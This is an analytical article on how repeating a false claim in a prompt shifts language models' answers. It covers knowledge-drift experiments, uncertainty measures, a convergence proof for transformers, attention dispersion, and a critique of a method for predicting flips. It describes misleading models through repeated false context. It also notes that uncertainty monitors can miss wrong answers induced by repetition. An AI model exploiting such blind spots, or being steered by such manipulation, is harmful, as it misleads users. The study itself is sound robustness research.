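| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 17.7 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the first two copies of the wrong answer. Going from five copies to ten lowered each model's accuracy by less than 3 points. In GPT-4o, the second copy lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the first, although it added no information. This is consistent with a model that, on most questions it gets right, initially favors the correct answer by a wide margin. The first copy removes much of that margin, and the second makes the wrong answer more likely than the correct one on many questions.

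The models with higher original scores on TriviaQA (79%, 72%, 50% and 43%) were also more resistant. This fits the idea that firmer knowledge makes a model more resistant, but the four models differ in many other ways. A lost correct answer also isn't always a switch to the asserted one. LLaMA-2-13B lost 17% of its correct answers when Fastowski and Kasneci simply asked again, and Mistral-7B kept only 86.6% of its correct answers after one random, irrelevant statement.

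The 2024 paper describes its results as drift in the models' knowledge and beliefs, though Fastowski and Kasneci acknowledge that text in a prompt does not change a model's internal knowledge. The last column of the table is also evidence against reading "drift" literally. After ten copies of the wrong answer, adding "true" to the instruction recovered 12 points for GPT-4o, so the model still had the right answer available on those questions. The same instruction recovered less than 4 points in the two weaker open models.

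In this experiment, GPT-4o still answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly after ten copies of the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite it to support the expectation that enough repetition will always change an answer.

### Why certainty returns

Fastowski and Kasneci also measured how uncertain the models were about the answers they gave, in three ways:

- Entropy, computed at each token over the ten most probable candidates and averaged over the answer.
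- Perplexity, exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens), which is 1 for a model that is certain of every token.
- Token probability, the plain average of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

With one extra statement in the prompt, GPT-3.5's wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.27, a perplexity of 1.16 and a token probability of 0.90, compared with 0.16, 1.08 and 0.94 for its correct answers. Across the models, uncertainty rose by as much as 56.6% when false information led to a wrong answer. As more copies of the statement were added, uncertainty about wrong answers fell steadily in all four models, in the most extreme case to 52.8% below its level on clean prompts. Uncertainty about the answers that stayed correct levelled out.

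Uncertainty should rise and then fall if the logit gap between two answers keeps moving in one direction. Entropy is 0.19 nats when the gap is −3, 0.69 at zero, and 0.19 again at +3, where the model is as certain as it was at the start but favors the other answer. Perplexity and token probability show the same pattern of uncertainty because they describe whichever answer the model prints. Low uncertainty after many repeats can therefore mean that the model has become confident in the wrong answer.

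Many of the questions answered wrongly after ten copies of the claim were still answered correctly after one. Answers that have only just flipped should be close to a tie between right and wrong, so adding them to the group of wrong answers would raise its average uncertainty. The average fell nonetheless, which suggests that the answers that flipped early became much more certain. Fastowski and Kasneci suspect that repetition convinces the models, but copying the claim from the prompt would produce the same figures.

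Uncertainty is a poor way to detect wrong answers. A monitor that looks for hesitant answers might catch the effect of a false statement made once but miss it when the statement is repeated ten times. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found the same problem without repetition. They rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to support plausible wrong answers. Three open models answered some of these questions mostly correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with the false one, and their uncertainty was still low when they gave the wrong answers. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

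### Does moving mean not knowing?

Recent experiments indicate that a model can abandon even answers it knows well, so a flip doesn't necessarily reveal ignorance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all of 30 samples. Its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Some of these flips may still reflect weak knowledge, because 30 correct samples don't prove firm knowledge, as the toy calculation showed.

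That reply doesn't work against *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), which compared facts that a model had right with facts that it had wrong. The researchers gave models a question together with database entries altered to lead to a wrong answer. They then measured how much the entries changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average divergence was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. In Qwen3.5-35B, it was 0.169 in both cases. The size of the shift therefore didn't indicate whether the model had known the answer. However, the false entries appeared only once, so the result doesn't rule out a difference after fifty repeats.

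Pham Van and Tran also showed that a model can still know the right answer when false entries lead it to give a wrong one. On questions that Qwen answered correctly by itself, it was right only 8.2% of the time after reading false entries, even when it was allowed to use its own knowledge. They then had the model write notes before answering that confirmed, contradicted or added to individual entries. With those notes in the prompt, Qwen was right 67.0% of the time, and Llama's figure rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

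### Which facts resist

Under some conditions, models still tend to resist wrong answers in the prompt more when their prior knowledge is stronger. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The study used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in the models' training data.

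When a single false sentence preceded the question, the subject's popularity made little difference in four of the five models, which followed the sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most popular subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it on 99.1% of all questions. In a second version, the model first gave its own answer and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1%, and popularity mattered in every model. Each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of the obscure subjects and 53.8% of the popular ones.

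Part of the added resistance may be copying, because the second version places the model's own answer in the context. Copying can't easily explain the effect of popularity, since the earlier answer is there for both obscure and famous subjects. The instruction mattered even more. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. When it told them to rely on the document, they followed it almost always. A model that changes its answer in the plain version of the test may therefore just be treating the sentence as the material it was supposed to use.

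Entropy, like popularity, is a useful predictor. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), a follow-up to the knowledge-drift experiment, disturbed answers by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which the model draws each token. Answers broke down sooner on facts that the model held with higher entropy, and answers about numerical facts held up better than others.

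Xu and colleagues instead tested what else a model knows about the subject. For each fact, they asked roughly eight related questions, which for Canberra might cover the location of Parliament House or the territory around the city. They scored each fact by multiplying the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. Among questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly all 30 times, they compared the top and bottom 35% by this score while adding up to ten speakers who gave the wrong answer. As they added speakers, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% in the top group and from 76% to 60% in the bottom group. The score therefore distinguished more resistant answers from less resistant ones, even though the model had given them all with equal consistency.

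## A proof that the effect of repetition levels off

In the toy calculation, copies of a claim compete with a stored answer, and their effect levels off because the formula limits how much they can add. Hu and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, the effect also levels off in the standard transformer architecture. As a prompt repeats one block of text more times, the logit gap approaches a fixed value. The proof relies on the repeated text eventually outweighing everything else in the prompt. This appears to include the question, which matters for how we interpret answers that never flip.

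### The prompt and the theorem

The prompt has three parts:

- y, the question and any fixed instructions, with m tokens.
- x, a block of T tokens, repeated N times.
- z, a suffix of n tokens, such as "Answer:".

The prompt is y x x … x z and has m + NT + n tokens. In one example, the question asks how many months a US senator served before he died, the repeated block is the sentence "'Five' is true.", and the suffix is a cue for the answer. Only N changes between prompts. The model predicts its answer from the vector at the last suffix token. This token is the same for every N, but each added copy moves it further from the question.

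Let E(N) be the vector at that last token after the final layer. The theorem states that E(N) approaches a finite limit as N grows without end, and that the same holds after every earlier layer. The logit gap is the inner product

g(N) = ⟨d, E(N)⟩

where d is the output weights for the asserted answer minus those for the reference answer. Since d is fixed, the gap also approaches a limit, g(∞).

### What the proof assumes

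The theorem applies to models that meet these conditions:

- The computation involves no randomness, and each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.
- A token's starting vector depends on the token alone. Information about position enters only through rotary position encoding, inside the attention step.
- The weights are finite, and all vectors stay within one fixed bound for every N, layer and position.
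- The steps between attention steps are continuous, and a small change in their input causes at most a proportionally small change in their output. These steps are layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, and the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately.
- The context window, the longest input the model accepts, is infinite.

The assumption that the vectors are bounded is mild. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the starting vectors have a maximum length. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't be longer than the longest vector they combine, and a continuous step can't turn a bounded set of vectors into an unbounded one. The vectors therefore stay bounded through a fixed number of layers.

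No real model meets the last condition, because context windows are finite. A window of 32,768 tokens holds about 5,400 copies of a six-token block. The theorem therefore gives the value that the gap would approach if the window were unlimited, and a real window may fill up long before the gap gets close to that value.

### Rotary position encoding

An attention head calculates how much weight to give an earlier token by comparing two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Their inner product, divided by a constant, is the attention score. The softmax function, which also turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into attention weights.

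Without position encoding, the score doesn't depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds this dependence by rotating the query and key vectors. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed, ω. Turning both points by the same angle leaves their inner product unchanged, so the score depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance δ between them.

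Suppose that one pair turns by 9 degrees per token, and that the query and key point in the same direction before the rotation. The pair's contribution to the score is then highest at distance 0, zero at distance 10 and lowest at distance 20. It is back at its highest at distance 40. In general, each pair contributes

a cos(ωδ) + b sin(ωδ)

where a and b depend on the contents of the two vectors but not on the distance. A head with 128 numbers in each query and key has 64 such pairs, so its score is a sum of at most 64 waves, which can rise and fall with distance but can't grow beyond a fixed maximum.

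### Averages over many copies

In the first layer, every copy of a given token has the same key and the same value, the vector that attention passes on. The copies differ only in their distance from the last token. The head's output there is

output = Σ exp(s)·v / Σ exp(s)

where s is the score of each position, v is its value and both sums run over all positions in the prompt. Dividing the top and the bottom by the number of positions turns each sum into an average. The output therefore converges if both averages do and the lower one doesn't approach zero, which the bound on the scores rules out.

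The average of a wave sampled at equally spaced distances always has a limit. For most waves, the highs and lows cancel in the long run, so the average tends to zero. The exception is a wave that completes a whole number of cycles between one copy of the claim and the next. It has the same height at every copy, so its average is that height.

The averages in the formula involve exp(s), not s, so Hu and colleagues expand the exponential as 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + … and cut the series off after enough terms. A product of waves is a sum of waves, so each cut-off series is a finite sum of waves and has a long-run average. Because the score has a maximum, the same number of terms is accurate enough at every distance.

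If μ(j) is the long-run average of exp(s) for the j-th token of the block, and v(j) is its value, the head's output approaches

Σ μ(j)·v(j) / Σ μ(j)

with both sums running over the T tokens of the block. Take an invented block with two tokens, one whose score is 2 cos(ωδ) and one whose score is always 0. A copy of the first token has a weight of 7.39 before normalisation at the best distance and 0.14 at the worst. If the copies spread evenly over the whole cycle, the average is 2.28, compared with 1 for the second token. In the limit, the copies of the first token together get 2.28/3.28, or 70%, of the attention. How close the nearest copy stands no longer matters.

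The model then combines its heads' outputs with a fixed matrix and passes the result through the normalisation and feed-forward steps. These operations are all continuous, so the first layer's output vector at the last token converges.

### Carrying the argument through the layers

From the second layer on, the copies no longer have identical keys and values, because "Sydney" in the third copy has attended to the question and two earlier copies, while "Sydney" in the 300th has attended to 299. The argument about averages depends on exact repetition, so it doesn't apply to these layers.

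The solution is to apply the same argument inside the repeated text. A token in the 300th copy also has a long run of copies before it, so its attention output is close to a limit. Tokens at the same place in late copies therefore have nearly the same vector. For any tolerance ε, there is a copy number beyond which all copies agree to within ε. The proof uses this to move up one layer at a time:

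1. Choose a small ε and find the copy number beyond which the copies differ by less than ε.
2. Replace the keys and values of all later copies with those of one reference copy, and replace the last token's query with its limit. This changes the averages by at most a constant times ε.
3. After this replacement the scores are sums of waves with fixed coefficients, as in the first layer, so the averages converge.
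4. The early copies, the question and the suffix contain a fixed number of tokens, so their part of the averages shrinks to zero as N grows.
5. Since ε can be as small as we like, the original averages converge too. The same steps applied inside the repeated text show that late copies also nearly agree in the next layer.

Repeating this for every layer proves the theorem. The theorem doesn't give a speed of convergence, which could be slow. In widely used models, the slowest rotary waves take tens of thousands of tokens or more to complete one cycle. Over 1,000 copies of a six-token block, a wave with a 40-token cycle averages less than 0.3% of its height. A cosine wave with a 50,000-token cycle completes only about an eighth of a cycle, and its average is still 91% of its height. A curve that looks flat after 1,000 copies may therefore still be some way from its limit.

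In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence of tokens with the same sequence plus one repeat of its last token. They prove that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, provided the effect of position fades with distance. They also point out that models often store numbers at low precision, so rounding makes two vectors identical once they are close enough. For the same reason, further copies of a block could in practice stop having any effect after a finite number.

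### What convergence leaves open

The theorem shows that g(∞) exists but not whether it is positive or negative. With enough copies, the asserted answer stays ahead of the reference answer if g(∞) is positive and stays behind if it is negative. The gap may cross zero before that point, so an asserted answer that leads after 20 copies could fall behind again after 500. The sign has to be measured on a particular model, and Hu and colleagues estimate it from the model's internal vectors.

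Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. The theorem supports this only in a weak sense. A reader who treated every copy as a new, independent report would raise the log-odds by the same amount each time, without limit. A transformer that meets the assumptions can't do this, because its gap can't exceed the length of d times the bound on the vectors. But this ceiling follows from the assumptions alone, so it also applies to a thousand independent reports, for which a steady rise would be correct. The proof adds that, under exact repetition, the gap converges to a value below the ceiling instead of continuing to fluctuate.

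Levelling off therefore doesn't show that a model has recognised the repetition. It also doesn't help distinguish persuasion from copying, because the proof doesn't depend on what the block means. The gap would also converge if the block denied the asserted answer or consisted of random words.

### The question drops out of the limit

Step 4 of the proof also implies that, in the first layer, the contribution of the tokens outside the block tends to zero as N grows. The question and suffix contain a fixed number of tokens, each with a limited weight, while the total weight of the copies grows in proportion to N. The appendix shows that the limiting output therefore contains only the block's values. It then shows the same for tokens in late copies and repeats the argument in each later layer, where the contribution of the early copies also tends to zero.

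Taken together, these steps suggest that the limit doesn't depend on the question at all. This is an inference from the proof and not a result that Hu and colleagues state. It follows layer by layer:

- At the start, the vector at the last token depends only on that token, and the vectors in the copies depend only on the block.
- After one layer, the vectors in late copies approach limits that depend only on the block. The vector at the last token approaches a limit that depends on the block and on the last token itself, which the model carries forward from layer to layer.
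- Each further layer combines only these ingredients, so the final vector depends on nothing else.

Even the suffix affects the limit only through its last token. If "Answer:" and "Wrong answer:" both end in a separate token for the colon, they lead to the same limit. The questions "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city hosted the 2000 Olympics?" also lead to the same limit as each other if the same sentence about Sydney is repeated endlessly after each.

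A separate theorem supports this inference. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance ε, there is a threshold δ such that if two of these prompts differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, their output probabilities are within ε of each other. For a given ε, δ depends only on the model. The theorem covers transformers with rotary encoding.

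Suppose two different 20-token questions are each followed by the same 1,000 copies of a six-token block and the same two-token suffix. The prompts differ in at most 20 of 6,022 tokens, or 0.33%. As the number of copies, N, grows, this share falls below any threshold, so the two outputs must converge. For questions of equal length, the inference therefore follows directly from the theorem by Pasten and colleagues. The theorem doesn't specify how large δ is for a given model, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.33% is small enough.

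The paper's wording suggests otherwise, as Hu and colleagues call the limits "query-dependent" in both the abstract and their conference poster. One possible explanation is that each question in their tests has its own asserted answer, and so its own block. The limits would then differ between test items even if the text of the question had no influence. The two answers being compared also change with the question, which changes d.

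Another explanation is how they estimate the limit. They run the model once at a large but finite N, average over the copies, and then add the exact contribution of the question and suffix. They also take the vectors entering each layer from that run. The estimate depends on the question because the question still has some weight at that N. Their formula for the limit, in the appendix on the estimator, contains only the values of the block. So "query-dependent" accurately describes the estimates, but probably not the limit.

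If nothing about the question remains in the limit, an answer that survives unlimited repetition, meaning g(∞) is negative, can't do so because the model knows the fact. The model would prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" only because of how it continues an endless run of sentences about Sydney followed by a colon. Knowledge can protect an answer only while the question still has enough influence for the model to retrieve the fact. The toy calculation in the previous section kept the stored answer's lead, m, constant for every N. That is a reasonable approximation for moderate repetition, but in the limit the lead should disappear along with the question.

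### Attention spreads out over long inputs

The question's vanishing share is a case of a more general property of softmax attention, which Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call dispersion. Suppose that a head attends to n tokens, and that its highest and lowest scores never differ by more than D. The weight w of any one token then satisfies

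exp(−D)/n ≤ w ≤ exp(D)/n

The upper limit follows from giving one token the highest possible score and every token in the denominator the lowest. As n grows with D fixed, every weight must shrink towards zero. Veličković and colleagues also prove that D has a fixed limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary that is built from softmax attention and continuous feed-forward steps. A head in such a transformer may focus sharply on one token in a short prompt, but its attention must spread out if the prompt is long enough.

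Dispersion affects each copy of a claim as much as it affects a token in the question. But the number of copies grows with the prompt while the question appears only once, so the copies' combined share of attention tends to 100%. Dispersion alone doesn't prove that the output settles, because an average over many tokens can keep changing as their contents change. To prove that it does, Hu and colleagues also need the claim to be repeated exactly.

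Veličković and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that had a single attention head. They trained it to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and then gave it larger sets. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The task is harder than keeping track of a question among identical sentences, because a large set contains many items nearly as large as the largest.

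An earlier paper, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), proves that replacing any symbol except the last in an input of length n changes the final vector by an amount of order 1/n. Pasten and colleagues note that this proof covers only transformers in which every token attends to the whole input. In the models behind chatbots, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token shares attention with only the few tokens before it. Pasten and colleagues therefore needed a different argument to show that an early token's influence still fades as the input grows.

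All of these results depend on the scores having a fixed maximum. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length solves the problem. If a token's original score is a and all others are 0, its weight before normalisation becomes exp(a ln n) = nᵃ, compared with about n for all the others together. If a is above 1, the token's share of the total weight grows towards 100% as the input gets longer. A model with this change wouldn't meet the assumptions of Hu and colleagues, so neither their theorem nor the inference about the question would apply to it. Pasten and colleagues found that the same kind of scaling made models much more sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

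A head could also attend only to the token with the highest score, which is softmax at a temperature of zero. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that this removes dispersion altogether but doesn't guarantee correct answers. Networks trained with ordinary softmax to find the largest of up to 16 items were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 when run at a temperature of zero. The scores they had learned contained small errors, which hardly mattered in small sets but were larger than the differences between close items in big ones. Restricting attention to nearby tokens also avoids dispersion, but the last token of a long prompt could then no longer attend directly to a question at the start.

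### How many copies it takes

A simple example gives an idea of the numbers involved. Suppose that a head gives one token in the question a score of 8 and every token in the copies a score of 0, and that each copy has six tokens. The question token's share of attention is then

exp(8) / (exp(8) + 6N)

Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the share falls to half at roughly 500 copies. The table also shows the result for a lower and a higher score.

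| Copies (N) | Score 5.7 | Score 8 | Score 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 33% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 33% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 97.8% |

The other two scores come from measurements by Veličković and colleagues. They gave two of Google's Gemma models a computer program of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest score in each attention head. The difference averaged 5.7 in the model with 2 billion parameters and 5.8 in the one with 7 billion. The largest differences were 14.8 and 32.7, respectively.

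A score of 8 is therefore somewhat higher than a typical head could give the question, so in an average head the question would fade sooner than in the example. But the range between heads matters more than the average, because every increase of 2.3 in the score multiplies the number of copies needed by ten. A head that gave the question a lead of 14.8 would still give it half its attention after more than 400,000 copies, far more than most context windows can hold. A few such heads could keep the question influential at any practical length.

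Additional layers also slow the loss. The early copies attend strongly to the question, and the last token can pick up information about it from them. Suppose that the tokens in the copies also give the question token a score of 8. After 1,000 copies, an average of about 55% of what the copies take in through attention comes from the question. In the second layer, the last token then gets 33% of its input directly from the question and 67% from the copies. Since 55% of the copies' share came from the question, the question's total share is about 70%. At 10,000 copies, the total is about 19%, compared with 5% by the direct route. Real models have dozens of layers, which give the information many more routes, but the proof shows that the contribution of every route eventually fades.

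The example also suggests that levelling off can have more than one cause. In the knowledge-drift experiment by Fastowski and Kasneci, accuracy had almost stopped falling after ten copies of a false statement. With a score of 8, the question still has 98% of the head's attention at that point, so the question's fading probably doesn't explain the result. More likely, the heads that do the copying already gave most of their attention to the false statement after a few copies. If so, the gap could stay nearly flat and then start moving again hundreds or thousands of copies later, when the question begins to fade.

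Pasten and colleagues tested how changing parts of a long, repetitive input affects a model's output. They asked models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then changed some of the zeros to ones. Changing one digit didn't change any model's prediction of the next digit in any of 100 altered sequences. Changes near the end had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none. One digit is about 0.5% of the sequence, a larger share than the question takes up in a prompt with 1,000 copies of the claim. But a model has no reason to change its prediction because of one different digit far back in the sequence, so this test doesn't show that the models lost the information.

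They also tested the models on a task in which one token should decide the answer, which was to say whether a short Python program contained a syntax error. Each program had two versions, one of them broken by a change to a single token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. Finding a syntax error also takes some knowledge of programming, so dispersion may not be the only reason for these failures.

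Barbero and colleagues tested memory for a single digit more directly and found that it was better when the digit came at the start of the prompt. They asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it had to name the first digit. They attribute the difference to the number of routes through the layers, since information from an early token can reach the final position through every token after it. In Hu and colleagues' prompts, the question has the same advantage because it comes before all the copies.

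A more direct test would keep the repeated block and suffix fixed and change only the question. If the inference from the proof is right, the next-token probabilities for the two questions should move closer together as the number of copies grows. The number of copies at which they become hard to tell apart would show how much repetition it takes for the question to stop affecting a particular model's answer. If the probabilities are still far apart at a thousand copies, what the model has learned about the fact may still explain why some answers don't change at that point.

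## Predicting which answers flip after a thousand repetitions

The theorem on levelling off guarantees that the logit gap settles, but it doesn't determine which answer ends up ahead or how many copies it takes. To measure this, Hu and colleagues repeated one sentence up to 1,000 times in six open models and tried to predict from the models' internal vectors which answers would flip.

### Models, questions and prompts

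The six models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (Falcon3-7B, Mistral-7B, Apollo-1-4B, Qwen3-4B, Falcon3-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). They are far weaker than current frontier models, most of which also reason before they answer. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models.

The questions came from three sources: 1,769 from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, 370 from Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 191 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The OpenBookQA prompts have three parts:

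1. The instruction "Reply with only one letter:", the question and four lettered options.
2. A sentence such as "A. a Tree is true.", repeated N times.
3. The cue "Answer:".

Hu and colleagues picked the repeated option at random. In this example, the repeated option is the correct answer, because the question asks what poison harms and the other options are a robot, a house and a car.

The other prompts contain a question without options, followed by N copies of a sentence such as "'Five' is true." and a cue for the answer. Hu and colleagues kept only questions for which the correct answer and a wrong one were each a single token in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary. Falcon and Mistral models have their own vocabularies, in which some of these answers may be several tokens long. The logit gap would then compare only the first token of each answer.

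Both kinds of prompt repeat the token whose logit the experiment measures. The prompts without options also end in an opening quotation mark. The same mark comes just before the asserted answer in every copy of the repeated sentence, so an induction head could match it and copy "Five". The experiment has no control that repeats a denial or the bare answer, so copying alone could explain the flips. The repeated sentence is also a weak claim, since "a Tree is true" gives no reason to believe it and doesn't mention poison.

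### Four responses to repetition

Hu and colleagues distinguish four patterns as N grows:

- **Immediate flip:** the asserted answer takes the lead after very few copies.
- **Late flip:** the reference answer stays ahead for many copies and then loses its lead.
- **Early levelling off:** the first copies have an effect, but further copies add little.
- **No change:** the model keeps its reference answer however often the claim appears.

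These patterns can overlap because some describe the answer and others describe how the gap moves. For example, the answer may flip at the first copy and the gap may also level off early, or the gap may move a long way without changing the answer.

The toy calculation for easy and hard questions, in which copies could add at most 8 logits, suggests that late flips should be rare. A stored answer with a lead of 7 logits flips at the 29th copy, and one with a lead of 7.9 flips at the 317th, so a late flip requires a lead just under 8. Late flips could also happen because the question's influence fades, and then the lead wouldn't need to be so close to the maximum that copies can add. The published results don't give the number of questions in each pattern, so we can't tell from them which explanation fits better.

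### The answer-shift metric

To follow the gap inside the model, Hu and colleagues apply the formula for the final logit gap to every layer. Let E(ℓ) be the vector at the last token after layer ℓ and d, as in the proof, the difference between the two answers' output weights. The answer-shift metric is the inner product

g(ℓ) = ⟨d, E(ℓ)⟩

which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It measures how far the internal vector points towards the asserted answer and away from the reference answer.

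Each attention step and each feed-forward step adds a vector to the one it receives, so the final gap is a sum of separate contributions:

final gap = starting value + attention contributions + feed-forward contributions

Suppose a two-layer model starts with a gap of −0.5. Its attention steps contribute +1.0 and +2.5, and its feed-forward steps contribute −1.2 and −0.8. The final gap is +1.0, so the asserted answer leads, and most of the push towards it came from attention in the second layer. Despite its name, the metric measures the gap, not the change in it. If repetition moves the gap from −10 to −2, the metric is −2, although the gap shifted by 8 logits.

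### The sampling estimator

The estimator starts from one run of the model with a large N. It then recalculates what each attention head passes to the last token:

1. Take the key and value vectors of the last copy and use them for all the other copies.
2. Pick D positions at random from the NT positions in the repeated text, where T is the number of tokens in one copy.
3. For each position, calculate the attention score s at its actual distance from the last token. Add up exp(s) over the sample, and separately add up exp(s) times the value vector.
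4. Multiply both sums by NT/D. With 6,000 positions and a sample of 600, for example, multiply by 10.
5. Add the exact terms for the question and the suffix, then divide the second sum by the first.

This gives the output of one head. The method then combines the heads, computes the feed-forward step, adds up the contributions of all layers and takes the inner product with d. If D is at least NT, it uses every position instead of a sample.

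The method's result is closer to an estimate of the logit gap at N copies than to the limit for infinite repetition. Hu and colleagues describe it on their conference poster as that limit, obtained from a single run, but the sampled positions all lie within that run's N copies, and the vectors entering each layer also come from the run. If all the copies had identical keys and values and the method went through every position, it would reproduce the run's own logit gap.

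One of the main results is that the estimated gaps closely match the actual ones for OpenBookQA questions with 1,000 copies. This is evidence that the copies have become nearly interchangeable inside the model, as expected from the proof for late copies. The match doesn't test whether the method can forecast answers, because the run that supplies the method's input already gives the true gap. A forecast would use a run with, say, 50 copies to predict the answer after 1,000. The estimator is more useful for explanation, since it shows which layers push the model towards the asserted answer.

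### How much had settled by 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues also measured how many layers' contributions to the gap had stopped changing by N = 1,000. They counted a layer as converged if its remaining variation was small compared with the total shift. The main text refers to an appendix for the exact criterion, but the appendix doesn't define it. At a tolerance of 0.1, between 87% and 100% of layers had converged, depending on the model, the set of questions and the type of step. The table gives the percentages at the strictest tolerance, 0.01, rounded to whole numbers, with attention steps before feed-forward steps.

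| Model | OpenBookQA | Mintaka | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 82 / 81 | 79 / 81 | 85 / 86 |
| Falcon3-3B | 87 / 88 | 93 / 94 | 95 / 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 / 91 | 66 / 69 | 73 / 73 |
| Apollo-1-4B | 80 / 79 | 87 / 91 | 93 / 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 / 84 | 87 / 90 | 93 / 94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 / 34 | 74 / 69 | 76 / 69 |

Most layers had nearly settled in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, where only 47.6% of the attention steps and 33.9% of the feed-forward steps met the strictest tolerance. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not specify a speed of convergence.

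A high share of converged layers doesn't guarantee a stable answer. If the few layers that do most of the copying are still changing, the gap can keep moving even when 90% of the layers have converged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token probabilities at different repetition counts is a more direct check. In the examples Hu and colleagues show, this divergence eventually levels off.

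Mistral-7B may have levelled off partly because of its design. *Mistral 7B*, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, describes a sliding window that lets each token attend to only the last 4,096 tokens in a layer. A thousand copies of a six-token sentence take up 6,000 tokens. With the window in use, the last token could attend directly to only about 680 copies and not to the question. Information from further back would have to pass through several layers, moving forward up to 4,096 tokens in each. Adding more than about 680 copies would not increase the number that the last token can attend to directly. Neither the theorem nor the estimator accounts for such a window.

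### Accuracy of the predictions

Hu and colleagues predicted a flip whenever the estimated gap was positive. They then compared this prediction with the model's actual behaviour for three kinds of change:

- **Transfer:** from one wrong answer to another.
- **Mislead:** from the correct answer to a wrong one.
- **Correct:** from a wrong answer to the correct one.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that were right, averaged over the six models.

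| Copies (N) | Transfer | Mislead | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| 750 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| 1,000 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 82.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable and not sensitive to N. But the averages combine opposite trends in individual models. Between 500 and 1,000 copies, accuracy for Falcon3-7B fell from 96.1% to 86.8% on Transfer, from 93.3% to 84.7% on Mislead and from 85.6% to 75.2% on Correct. Accuracy also fell in all three categories for Mistral-7B, but rose in all three for Apollo-1-4B and Qwen3-4B. Estimates of the limit should generally become more accurate as N grows, so the two declines need an explanation. Mistral's sliding window can't fully explain them if Falcon3-7B attends to the entire prompt, as the theorem assumes.

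### What a fixed guess would achieve

An accuracy of 85% means little if 90% of the answers flip, because always guessing "flip" would be right 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues don't report how many answers flipped, but readers can work out much of the missing information from a second score they do report, F1.

F1 depends on how we label the two outcomes. Take a flip as the positive outcome. Let TP be the share of all cases in which the method correctly predicts a flip, and TN the share in which it correctly predicts no flip. Accuracy, ACC, is TP + TN, and the share of errors is 1 − ACC. By definition,

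F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 1 − ACC)

Solving for TP gives

TP = F1 · (1 − ACC) / (2 · (1 − F1))

For Falcon3-7B on Transfer with 500 copies, accuracy is 96.1% and F1 is 98.0%. True positives (correctly predicted flips) therefore make up 0.98 × 0.039 / 0.04, or about 95.6%, of all cases, which leaves about 0.5% for true negatives. The published scores are rounded to one decimal place, so the share of true negatives could be anywhere from 0 to about 4%. Either way, the answer flipped in almost every case that the method predicted correctly.

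Always guessing "flip" would be right in the 95.6% of cases where the method correctly predicted a flip, plus any flips among the 3.9% that the method got wrong. This fixed guess would therefore be right in 95.6% to 99.5% of cases, compared with 96.1% for the method. The method's advantage can't be larger than 0.5 percentage points, because it correctly predicted that an answer wouldn't flip in only 0.5% of cases.

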